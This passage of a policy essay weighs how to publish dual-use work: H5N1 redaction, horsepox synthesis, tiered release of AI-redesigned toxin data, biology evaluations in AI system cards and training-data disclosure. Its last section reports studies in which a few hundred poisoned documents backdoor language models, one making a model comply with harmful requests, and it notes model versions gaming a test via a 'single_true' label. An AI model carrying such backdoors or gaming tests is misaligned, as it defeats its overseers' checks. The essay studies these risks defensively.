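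The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the computer scientist Bill Joy objected in *The New York Times* that the virus's genome amounted to a weapon design. The researchers answered that they needed to learn what had made the virus so lethal and to test drugs and vaccines against it. Later animal experiments found that some existing drugs and vaccines offered protection. This was a benefit, but a few secure laboratories could probably have run those experiments without a public genome. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, noted that the government could not have stopped him from publishing unless it had classified the work.

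### H5N1: redaction and reversal

H5N1 bird flu has killed a large share of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads from person to person. In 2011 two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made laboratory versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for humans. Ron Fouchier led one team at Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin. The advisory board saw the papers only after the teams had finished the experiments and submitted the work to *Science* and *Nature*.

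In December, according to NIH (2011), the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions, because they mattered to public health, but leave out methods and other details that could help someone repeat the experiments to do harm. It also asked the authors to explain their safety precautions and the purpose of the work. The health department agreed and passed the recommendations on as non-binding advice. CIDRAP's *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012) reports that the board was worried about accidents as well as terrorism. In a longer statement the following January, the board argued that the possible harm was unusually great and that full publication would not bring enough benefit to justify the risk.

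Opponents of redaction had a strong public health argument. Laboratories in countries with infected poultry could watch for the changes that the two teams had found, but only if they knew what the changes were. The World Health Organization (WHO) warned on December 30, in a statement collected in the National Academies' *Official Statements*, that the research could undermine a new agreement on pandemic flu. The agreement has countries share virus samples and receive benefits such as vaccines in return. Countries that had supplied samples, including Indonesia, would have had good reason to resent losing access to the results.

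On March 29 and 30, 2012, the board met again to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some clarification (CIDRAP, *NSABB wants clarifications in Fouchier's H5N1 manuscript*). Fouchier's revision made it clearer that ferrets infected through the air had not died. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) concluded that the revised papers did not appear to enable immediate misuse, and that new evidence had strengthened the case for using the findings in surveillance.

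NIH director Francis Collins and the health secretary accepted the advice in April. The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* quotes Collins as saying the information had "clear value". *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

Board member Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist, complained to NIH that the agenda and choice of speakers had steered the March meeting towards publication. Six members still voted against publishing Fouchier's paper, so the new evidence had not persuaded everyone. No attack based on either paper is known, but that is weak evidence about who was right, because the board had feared a rare event with enormous consequences.

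### Why redaction failed

The December plan depended on giving the full text to people who needed it, but nobody had a way to do that. *Science* had said its response would depend heavily on a written, transparent government plan for sharing the omitted details with responsible scientists. The government began work on one, but somebody would have to decide which of the world's flu laboratories qualified, settle disputes between countries, and stop recipients from passing the text on. In February, experts convened by the WHO concluded that such a system could not be ready in time, and favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay.

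Export law made selective sharing even harder. American export rules largely exempt research that scientists intend to publish openly, but details that a journal withholds can lose this exemption. Sending them to a foreign laboratory might then require a licence. Rules intended to keep dangerous knowledge from enemies could therefore have also blocked health officials in the countries most at risk from receiving it. Full publication avoided this problem.

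The Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence even to send his revised manuscript to *Science*. He applied under protest and received the licence in April 2012. A Dutch court upheld the requirement in 2013, but an appeals court set that ruling aside in 2015 without deciding whether he had needed a licence.

The findings had also already spread. Fouchier had described his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and colleagues, reviewers and officials had seen the manuscripts. Redaction could still have kept the exact details from many people, but a determined group could have looked for them in several places. And the published conclusions would have confirmed that the experiment worked.

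In March, the board stressed an urgent need for better processes for communicating this kind of research, according to Center for Vaccine Ethics and Policy's *NSABB Policy Update* (2012). A new US policy, released as the meeting began, was meant to catch problems earlier. Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* explains that the policy required federal agencies to assess proposals involving listed pathogens for dual-use risk. If precautions were not enough, an agency could ask for voluntary redaction, classify the work or withdraw its funding.

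### Horsepox and the choice of journal

The next major dispute fell largely outside the American system. In January 2018 a University of Alberta team funded by the drug company Tonix reported that it had made horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct, from commercially produced DNA. Horsepox is not known to be a serious threat to people, but it is related to the smallpox virus, which vaccination eradicated. The experiment suggested that someone might recreate that virus too.

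The team hoped to develop a safer smallpox vaccine and argued that experts already knew such a synthesis was possible. Critics answered that newer, safer vaccines already existed, and that a full account of a successful attempt would help others more than knowing it was possible in theory. The critics had the better argument about benefits, because there was little need for another vaccine. The added risk from publication is harder to judge, because the result had already become public through a WHO meeting and press reports in 2016 and 2017.

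Two other journals had rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* accepted it. *PLOS ONE*'s committee for dual-use research judged that the benefits outweighed the risks. But an author can submit a refused paper to another journal. Suppose five journals would each independently refuse a dangerous paper 80% of the time. The chance that all five refuse is 0.8^5, or about 33%, so the paper has about a 67% chance of appearing somewhere. Bostrom and two colleagues had already named this pattern the "unilateralist's curse" in a 2016 paper: when any member of a group can act alone, the most optimistic member tends to decide for everyone. Real journals don't judge independently, and one that knows of an earlier refusal may be more careful, but an author doesn't have to disclose it.

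### A tiered release for AI-designed proteins

In 2025, a team led by Microsoft faced the same publication problem as the H5N1 researchers, but with much more time to prepare. In late 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann were preparing an example for a workshop on AI and biosecurity when they found that freely available AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that DNA companies' screening software no longer recognised them. That software mostly looks for similarity to known natural sequences. Two large companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, tested thousands of redesigned versions of one toxin, and their systems let them through.

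This flaw was in screening software, which could be patched. The team told a few trusted contacts and worked confidentially for ten months with DNA companies, biosecurity groups and officials to test the screening systems and write patches. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the patches greatly improved detection of the redesigned proteins most likely to work, though some still got through. The team worked on computers, so it showed a weakness in the screening but not that the redesigned proteins would be toxic.

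The team published in *Science* on October 2, 2025, after the patches were in wide use. But other researchers would need some of the sensitive material to check the results, and a criminal could use it to look for the remaining gaps. *When AI Meets Biology* (Horvitz, 2025) recounts that the team consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations, some of which wanted everything published while others urged restraint.

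The solution was to sort the data and code by hazard. The lowest tier holds low-risk summaries. Higher tiers hold sensitive technical data and, at the most restricted level, the critical software. Researchers who want access apply to IBBIS with their name, affiliation and intended use. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist doing relevant work. Approved applicants must sign an agreement suited to the material, which includes a promise of confidentiality.

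The scheme also includes long-term arrangements. IBBIS can release material once the risk has fallen, and another trusted organisation can take over if IBBIS closes. Microsoft's team gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently. These arrangements matter because a secret archive with no owner or budget could be lost, stolen or permanently closed.

| | H5N1 redaction, 2011–2012 | Wittmann release, 2025 |
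|---|---|---|
| Withheld material | Methods and details needed to repeat the experiments | Sensitive data and code |
| Earlier circulation | Conference talk; manuscripts already shared | Confidential work with selected partners |
| Body that grants access | None ready | IBBIS, with an expert committee |
| Defence in place at publication | No equivalent of a patch | Updated screening software |

Horvitz believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access to manage an information hazard. His account doesn't say how many people have applied, how many the committee has refused or how long a decision takes. Without these figures, outsiders can't tell whether the committee is blocking useful research or approving almost everyone. IBBIS could publish these figures each year without revealing the sensitive material.

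The precedent also applies less widely than it seems to. Readers could understand and act on the main finding without the restricted files, and the DNA companies that most needed those files had taken part from the start. In the H5N1 case, however, foreign health laboratories wanted the dangerous details themselves. A similar scheme for a pathogen would have to include many more recipients in many more countries, and export law could still restrict it.

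Patches also protect only the customers of companies that use them. More than 40 companies and organisations belong to the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agree to screen orders, but membership is voluntary. The US government is using its purchasing power to extend screening. Researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA and similar products from approved suppliers by July 13, 2027, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's running list of regulatory changes.

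### The 2026 American policy

US rules on dual-use research have changed repeatedly since the H5N1 dispute. A policy combining the earlier rules was due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, an executive order required officials to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Officials finished more than ten months late, on July 20, 2026.

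The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) applies mainly before an experiment starts. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more dangerous in specified ways and could have serious consequences for society. A new independent body must review any project that might fall into this category. Scientists must state in writing whether their proposals do, and the body may check up to a quarter of the negative answers each year. A scientist or institution can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false answer.

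The policy's instructions on publication are much weaker. If a journal asks, authors must describe their precautions, any conditions their funding places on sharing information, and the status of their institution's review. Journals "should consider" having a procedure for such papers, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual. A project's risk plan can include warning publishers before submission. U.S. government guidance under the policy it replaced had separate recommendations on communicating findings responsibly.

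The new policy's definition of serious consequences does include information hazards, so a project might lose funding partly because of what its results would teach others. The policy gives no test for when information is that dangerous. ASPR's summary of the same title (2026), from the health department's preparedness office, adds that the policy is not intended to impede researchers from publishing basic or applied research. Those two positions are compatible if reviewers stop the worst experiments early and leave the rest alone, but a cautious university may avoid any work that looks close to what the policy prohibits.

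SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the vague wording of the new U.S. policy on risky pathogen research will cause confusion. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) warn that restricting carefully regulated research could leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

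Agencies were supposed to issue key guidance by November 17, 2026. Under NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects that the agency has flagged as potentially dangerous stay on hold until its own requirements are ready. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School was still telling its researchers to watch for those requirements.

The policy does not restrict most computational work. Researchers may design a new organism on a computer unless the project involves a country, institution or person on a list of concern, though the policy does apply if they plan to make the organism in a laboratory. The White House will convene a group to monitor research that combines AI and biology. The ban would probably not have covered the Wittmann project, which was purely computational, so the team would still have had to devise its own rules for publishing.

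### Access levels for biological data

AI can also make a biological dataset useful to many people who couldn't interpret it themselves, because the data can be used to train a model that helps them. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) treats such training data as essential to a capable model and therefore worth protecting.

A related proposal in *Science*, *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), would assign data to "Biosecurity Data Levels" modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories, with stricter controls at higher levels. According to *Bioinfohazards*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with co-author Jassi Pannu, only about 1% of data would need restriction, and the rest would stay open. Pannu told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers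 should still have access to the restricted data, but that nobody should post them where downloads are anonymous.

The best evidence for restricting data comes from two families of biological AI models, Evo and ESM. Their developers left out certain datasets, such as the genomes of viruses that infect humans. According to the podcast, this dramatically reduced the models' performance on dangerous tasks while leaving desirable abilities intact. But Axios points out that if the missing data are still online, someone else can download the model and train it on them. The main argument for controlling data at their source is that one developer's exclusion is so easy to undo. The proposal's main limit is that nobody can recall genomes that have been public for years, so restrictions would do most for data that scientists have not yet published.

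Each developer currently has to guess which data pose a meaningful risk. Pannu says that no expert-backed guidance exists, so some companies voluntarily leave out viral data. A shared scale would at least let developers make the same choice for the same reasons. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the security nonprofit NTI, makes a similar proposal for restricting the riskiest biological AI tools.

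Biologists already accept controlled access for privacy reasons. NIH keeps some human genetic data in restricted repositories to protect the people who supplied it, and proposed tighter rules in December 2025. Scientists know how to apply for such data and work under the conditions attached. Researchers can usually wait a few weeks for access, but not during an outbreak.

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) raises this objection but praises the proposal. The virus's genome was posted openly online in January 2020, and vaccine developers began designing from it within days. If the first laboratory had needed to classify the data and check every applicant, some of that time would have gone on paperwork. Bloomfield, Black and their co-authors want governments to reassess restrictions regularly, but an annual review would be far too slow for a new epidemic.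 A workable system would need emergency rules written in advance, including who may lift a restriction and how quickly. Redaction failed in 2012 because no one had made such preparations.

Managed access could also make some data easier to obtain. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes a national framework partly because American biological data are held in separate collections that are hard to use together. A researcher who now must negotiate with several institutions might prefer one application with clear rules. That benefit would depend on fast decisions and steady funding.

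## Evaluation reports and system cards

AI developers face much the same problem as biology journals when they publish the results of testing what a model knows about dangerous biology. These results usually form a chapter of the system card, and outsiders use them to judge whether the company has understood the risk. The table divides such a chapter into seven parts, some of which could help an attacker far more than others. Developers use "elicitation" to mean drawing out a model's full ability, for example by removing its safeguards, giving it tools or letting it try several times.

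| Part of the report | What an outside reader needs | What an attacker could gain |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | The kind of attacker, the kind of weapon and the ability that would matter | Little, unless it singles out a promising agent or route |
| Test questions | Their number, format and authors, with a typical example | A great deal from a full set with answers; little from a redacted example |
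| Elicitation | Model version, safeguards on or off, tools, time and number of attempts | Possibly a lot from exact prompts; almost nothing from time limits |
| Scores | Averages, best runs and margins of error | A hint about which model to try |
| Comparison with experts | Who the experts were, how many took part and how they scored | Almost nothing |
| Remaining weaknesses | The kinds of mistake the model makes and how serious they are | Some idea of what to double-check |
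| Conclusion | Which results decided it, and what would have changed it | Almost nothing |

Readers mostly need to know how the company ran the test, and the company can usually publish that without revealing any biological details.

### Mythos 5.1's biology tests

The biology section of the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers all seven parts. Anthropic first describes the two threat scenarios behind its thresholds, in which someone with basic training makes a known weapon or a well-funded team develops a new one. Neither description names a pathogen, but a reader can still tell what the tests should measure.

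Three automated tests address the first scenario. On two long virology tasks, the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treats as notable. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which measures the ability to fix laboratory procedures that have gone wrong, it scored 0.58, while human experts averaged 0.221. In the last test, a model must design DNA that would get past DNA companies' screening software. Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, well below the lower of Anthropic's two levels of concern. Anthropic plans to drop this test because it increasingly doubts that a high score means the DNA would work. Readers need that caveat to interpret the result, and it doesn't help an attacker.

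Anthropic leaves out the questions, the model's answers and the names of the ten pathogens. It gives no reason for these omissions, though the risk of misuse is obvious. The only reason it gives for keeping test material private concerns accuracy rather than misuse, and applies to two tests of biological design that it ran with the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics. The material for those tests is unpublished, so Anthropic is confident that no model was trained on it.

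On elicitation, Anthropic says it used an earlier, helpful-only version of the model for the expert sessions and the first-scenario tests because refusals would have lowered the scores. It also reports that in one of the design tests the model had two hours of tool use, a million tokens and eight attempts. It doesn't publish the prompts.

The way refusals are scored can determine whether a model is above a threshold. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra 60 multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that scientists rarely write down, and set the threshold at 80%. Astra scored 63.33%, equivalent to 38 correct answers. When OpenAI counted every refusal as correct, the score rose to 90%, or 54 answers. The model's real ability lies somewhere between these two scores. If OpenAI had published only one of them, readers wouldn't know that this test alone can't settle whether the model is above the threshold.

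Readers also need to know what a company means by "expert". Anthropic compares its VCT score with the average virologist's 22.1%. OpenAI uses the same test but sets its threshold at 31%, its estimate of an 80th-percentile virologist's score, based on 36 experts. Both companies' latest models score well above both figures, but a model that scored between them would be above expert level by Anthropic's standard and below it by OpenAI's.

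The second scenario was harder to judge. Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's first benchmark on both of the Dyno design tests. On one of them, its predictions beat the 90th-percentile score among 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning and biology. Anthropic still concluded that the model could not replace a rare specialist, mainly because experts who worked with it found that it seldom had original ideas, gave over-optimistic plans until challenged, made errors of scale, and occasionally misreported what published papers had found.

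That conclusion therefore rests on the evidence outsiders are least able to check. Two chemists among the experts rated the model about as useful as a knowledgeable specialist, but a third gave it zero. The experts also worked with the helpful-only version, whose weaknesses Anthropic suspects are somewhat worse than the finished model's. An independent reviewer would want to read the transcripts, but they record specialists and a model without safeguards developing catastrophic scenarios. They are probably the most dangerous documents the evaluation produced, so Anthropic is right not to publish them.

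Anthropic was able to be much more open about an exercise with a defensive goal. Five biologists with doctorates, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but the graders could not reliably tell their plans from the others. Seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. Anthropic names the disease and describes a trade-off that the specialists noticed and the model missed.

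Five teams is a small sample, and skill at defence may not carry over to attack. But the result counts somewhat against Anthropic's conclusion, because generalists with the model largely closed the gap with specialists. A reader could reasonably give it more weight than the company did. Harmless tasks that need the same skills as harmful ones give outsiders specific evidence for debating such conclusions.

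### The STREAM reporting standard

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, set out a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. They consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies, and wrote 28 criteria, in six groups that closely match the parts in the table. A report earns a full point, half a point or nothing for each criterion that applies. Under elicitation, for instance, listing the methods used earns half a point. Full credit requires much more detail, including limits on time and text and, if possible, examples of the prompts.

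Under STREAM, only information in the report itself counts. Anthropic refers readers to its earlier system cards for detailed descriptions of the virology tests, so those descriptions would not count. The rule is useful because a reader who has to gather the evidence from several long documents will probably miss some of it.

STREAM deals with hazardous detail in two ways, the first of which is redaction. Companies should provide at least one sample question and answer for each test, but may black out the dangerous parts. The standard's invented example leaves out the pathogen's name and every laboratory step, but still shows the type of task, the approximate length of a good answer, and a note that the question is of about average difficulty. A specialist could use this to judge whether the test measures something relevant, without the example giving a criminal instructions to follow.

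The second is attestation, which lets a company withhold a sensitive detail without losing marks if it shows the detail to an independent party, such as a government AI security institute, and publishes that party's statement. Anthropic could do this with its expert transcripts by letting a qualified outsider read them in private and say publicly whether they support the company's conclusion.

When a company shows withheld material only to an outside expert, readers have to trust that expert, who may be short of time or reluctant to annoy the company. STREAM, by McCaslin and colleagues, measures only the quality of the reporting, so a full and honest account of a badly designed test would score well. It also lets companies withhold proprietary methods, not just dangerous ones. The requirement to show the material to someone is still useful, because it is harder to convince an expert who has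 read an embarrassing result that it is hazardous than to say so in public.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compared three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. The reports, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, were written before the standard existed. Of the 23 criteria in the comparison, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report, and the other seven by none. All three reports lacked sample questions, a full account of elicitation, and a concrete statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Reed and colleagues had all helped to write STREAM, so they were scoring reports against their own standard, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment.

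A small omission in an evaluation report can mislead readers. OpenAI tested o3 on a version of the VCT in which each question has a single correct answer, and o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that helped create the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct answer. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so the easier format had probably hidden progress in a dangerous skill. SecureBio published its recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it. But a sentence about the limits of the easier format would have warned readers without helping an attacker.

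### Why some test questions stay private

Companies have two reasons to keep test questions private. The first is misuse, since a set of hard questions about handling viruses, with the answers, could help an attacker who is stuck. The second is contamination. Public questions often end up in the text that later models learn from, and a model that has seen the answers can score well without understanding the subject.

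Both reasons apply to the VCT. SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed its 322 questions with 57 virologists, according to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*. They do not publish the full set. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that the virologists averaged 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, even with internet access. The answer key therefore contains practical advice that most experts can't readily find. It will become less useful to an attacker if models that lack safeguards and can answer the same questions become widely available.

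An example with invented numbers shows how much contamination can distort a score. Suppose a model has the knowledge of an average virologist and would get 22% of the questions right without having seen them, but has memorised the answers to 30% of them. It will score 30% plus 22% of the remaining 70%, or about 45%. The company would conclude that the model was twice as good as an expert. Public questions can also make a model look safer than it is, if a developer trains it to refuse those questions but it still answers similar ones.

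The risk of contamination doesn't justify withholding every example, because publishing one of 322 questions can change the score by only about 0.3 percentage points. Reed and colleagues make the same argument for publishing a single item. If misuse is the only concern, a company can publish the harmless questions and keep the rest private.

The test's developers have since separated some of this material. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanied an open-weight model, describes a revised VCT of 279 questions that leaves out explicitly hazardous material, while a separate test covers pathogens relevant to weapons. Contamination is therefore a stronger reason than security for keeping the revised questions private. The security case for secrecy is much stronger for the separate test.

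Keeping tests private also prevents outsiders from finding mistakes in them. OpenAI used to give models five candidate proteins and ask which would bind to a target, without saying that exactly one was correct. When its staff read the transcripts, they found that some unfinished versions of the model had worked this out from a label in the test software containing "single_true". OpenAI disclosed the flaw and retired the test. Nobody outside the company could have found the flaw from the scores, so readers depend on developers to look for such errors and disclose them.

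### Whether announcing a capability attracts attackers

McCaslin and colleagues warn that a report may also create an attention hazard, but they offer no data on how often this happens. The best-known evidence is al-Zawahiri's 1999 memo about biological weapons. The memo is good reason to think public alarm can influence what a terrorist group considers, but it is weak evidence that one more test score deep in a system card would.

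It is also already public knowledge that AI models have expert-level virology skills, because the titles of the two articles on the VCT said so as a warning. A later report that a new model is somewhat better adds little to what an attacker could already have read. A more specific report carries more risk. If a company said which stage of making a weapon its model helped with most, an attacker would learn where to concentrate.

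SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* handles a borderline case sensibly. SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of the OpenAI model and found that it could reliably identify a way past one commercial DNA-screening program. The public summary gives this result without describing the method. It adds that the method was already known, that a criminal would find it inconvenient, and that the version with safeguards refused the task. Screening companies learn of a weakness to investigate, and the qualifications make the finding less tempting to people who might misuse it.

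The same summary also reports that, after the model's limited release, its safeguards refused 66% of high-risk biology prompts, whereas the best models refuse more than 90%. An attacker could use this figure to choose the model, but could also discover the weakness by trial and error, and publishing the figure gives OpenAI a strong reason to improve the safeguards.

Developers could measure the attention effect better than anyone else because they have records of what users ask. They could count the dangerous biology requests that their classifiers flag before and after an announcement. But companies usually announce a capability on the day they release the model, when new users arrive anyway, so the count could rise for either reason. A company could get a cleaner comparison by publishing its biology results a few weeks after release for some models, although the public would have to wait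 for them.

### What developers leave out, and why

In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asked a group of academics for advice on regulating advanced AI. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommends a "trust but verify" approach. It calls for companies to publish more about their safety practices and how they test models before release, and for legal protection for outside evaluators and whistleblowers so that someone can check what the companies publish. Publishing threat scenarios, scores and conclusions fits that approach and does little harm because they are general. Answer keys and expert transcripts are riskier to publish, but outside evaluators can check them in private.

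*Blueprints of Trust* (Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "hazard-aware" system card that would make a similar division easier for flaws in AI systems. The developer would keep the card up to date after release. It would describe the system's purpose, its performance and where it fails, and would list safety problems the developer has fixed. Each problem would get an identifier, like the catalogue numbers for software flaws. Customers could then check whether a product includes a particular fix, and the card would not need to explain how to exploit the flaw.

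The scheme works best for hosted models. For an open-weight model, an entry about a fixed flaw could show attackers that older copies still have it. Developers would also have to time entries carefully, because even a catalogue number can alert attackers early, as in the PHP case.

Most of what developers leave out does not look especially dangerous. Companies averaged 40 out of 100 on the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores developers on how much they disclose, down from 58 the year before. They were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used, and the use and effects of their models. Much of this information would interest competitors and copyright lawyers, but not someone who wanted to poison people. IBM scored 95, which shows that a company can disclose nearly everything the index covers, though IBM's models are less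 capable than the leading ones, so describing them is less dangerous.

The index records what companies disclose but not why they withhold the rest, so it can't prove a commercial motive. It also covers far more than dangerous capabilities. The comparison by Reed and colleagues is narrower but reveals more about biology. They suggest that companies might withhold details of elicitation because the details could help attackers or are commercially valuable. Neither reason explains why no company stated in its report what results would have changed its conclusion. Such a statement would be almost useless to an attacker or a competitor, although it could embarrass the company later.

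Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro also left out the scores of human experts, which other researchers had already published. When Reed and colleagues added them, Gemini beat the experts on three tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the humans had taken a harder version of one test. Leaving the scores out kept nothing from attackers, but it made it harder for ordinary readers to see that the model performed about as well as an expert.

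Reporting has improved since then. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra gives a threshold for each of its eight current biology tests and explains how it was set. For three of the newer tests, OpenAI admits that choosing a threshold was difficult and that it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts. Readers can now see how close the model came to each threshold and argue about whether the threshold is right.

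Developers still rarely say why a particular detail is missing. In its September system card, Anthropic notes that it redacted many measures of how much AI is speeding up the company's research from the public version of its latest risk report because they are sensitive. That could mean the measures would help a competitor, be dangerous in the wrong hands, or both. If companies said whether they withheld each detail because it was hazardous, because it was commercially sensitive or because publishing it would compromise a test, readers would know which omissions to accept and which to challenge.

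## Training data documentation

Anyone who suspects that a model has memorised its test questions would want to search its training data for them. Copyright holders, researchers who study bias and people whose personal details are online also have reasons to ask what data a company used to train its model. The European Union and California now require developers to publish a summary of their training data, but not the data themselves.

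### What the EU and California require

The EU requirement covers every general-purpose model, including open-source models that are exempt from the AI Act's technical documentation rules. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form that requires developers to name and link to each large public dataset they used. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3% of the public data of its type, such as text or images, used to train the model. Developers who collected web pages themselves must also name their crawlers, give the collection period, and list the top 10% of domains by amount of content taken. Small companies can instead list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

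Developers are allowed to disclose much less about other sources. They state whether they licensed data from rights holders, but not from whom. They don't have to name other private datasets unless these are already publicly known, and they can keep the exact mix of sources private. They give the total amount of text as one of three ranges, the middle one being 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They describe only in general terms how they kept out illegal material, for example with keyword lists or classifiers. The Commission justifies these limits as protection for trade secrets, not as a security measure.

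Since August 2, 2025, developers have had to publish a summary with each new model. They have until August 2, 2027 to publish summaries for older models. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

California's law, AB 2013, has applied since January 1, 2026, and covers generative AI systems released since the start of 2022. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, requires a "high-level summary" covering 12 topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, whether they contain copyrighted or personal information, and whether the developer cleaned them and why. The law counts testing a model as part of training it, so a developer may have to mention its private test questions, though only in outline. It exempts systems used solely for security or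 for operating aircraft, and military or national security systems available only to the federal government.

It is still unclear how general a summary can be. The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that legislators replaced an earlier requirement to describe each dataset. In *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026*, Crowell & Moring asks whether a phrase as vague as "trained on a large corpus of internet text and images" would be enough. Popular AI (2026) reports in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* that OpenAI's summary groups the data for its various systems into broad sources, such as public material, partners, users and synthetic data. An attacker would learn almost nothing from these categories, and neither would an illustrator trying to find out whether a model had trained on a particular drawing.

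### xAI's challenge to the California law

xAI sued in December 2025 to block AB 2013. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company's description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI also argues that the law is too vague and that it violates the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak. California replies that the summaries are ordinary factual statements about a product, and that xAI hasn't identified a specific trade secret it would have to publish.

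On March 4, 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law for xAI while the case continued, because the company hadn't shown that it was likely to win. The Ninth Circuit appeals court heard xAI's appeal on November 18. Popular AI reports that the court had published no decision by November 28, so the law remains in force.

The two sides are arguing mainly about competitors. xAI says that even a partial account of its data sources could show rivals what data to collect. But the outcome could also affect security against misuse. At the hearing, one judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. If the courts let a state demand much more, it could ask for filtering rules or lists of removed documents, which would help an attacker more than anything in the current summaries.

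### Where to plant malicious content

Much training data comes from websites where anyone can post, so an attacker can try to change what a model learns by publishing malicious material and waiting for a developer to collect it. Researchers call this data poisoning. It can give a model a backdoor, meaning the model behaves normally until a prompt contains a particular trigger.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), by Carlini and colleagues, found that attackers could feasibly get malicious examples into ten popular datasets. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind on a web-scale dataset. One weakness was that publishers often share a dataset as a list of web addresses, and the content at those addresses can change later. The researchers supplied an update to the most popular download tool that let it check whether a file had changed. This defence requires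 slightly more disclosure, because publishers have to release a digital fingerprint of each file along with its address.

A later study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), suggests that attackers need surprisingly few malicious documents. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They added 100, 250 or 500 malicious documents to each model's training data to make it produce gibberish in response to a trigger. One hundred documents weren't enough, but 250 worked on models of every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the training data. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of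 the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

Making a model produce gibberish is a simple attack, and today's leading models are much larger than the ones in the study. In a separate experiment with a different backdoor, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. But Souly and colleagues also poisoned the later training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, creating a backdoor that made it comply. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their percentage of the training data.

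These findings make a list of sources less useful to an attacker. If poisoning required a fixed share of the data, an attacker would need to know which sites supplied most of it. When a few hundred documents are enough, almost any site that the developer collects might do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer uses 60% of the sites where an attacker could post. An attacker without a list would need to post about 417 documents for 250 to be collected, while one with a complete list would need to post only 250. The list would save some effort, but the attack would be possible without it.

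The EU's list of domains is still the part of either summary most likely to help someone poison training data. A developer that collected pages from 5 million domains would have to name ten percent of them, or 500,000. These would include many small sites that an attacker might never have considered and whose owners may not check what people post. However, developers can wait to publish the list until they release the model, after they have collected its data. The list would then help an attacker only if the developer used the same sites again.

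The list helps defenders only a little. A site's owner can learn that a developer used its pages and watch more carefully for suspicious posts. But Zingg and colleagues point out that poisoned documents are hard to find even when a developer publishes all its training data, because attackers can disguise them. Theoretical work suggests that some backdoors would be undetectable even with full access to the model.

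### When filtering rules are public

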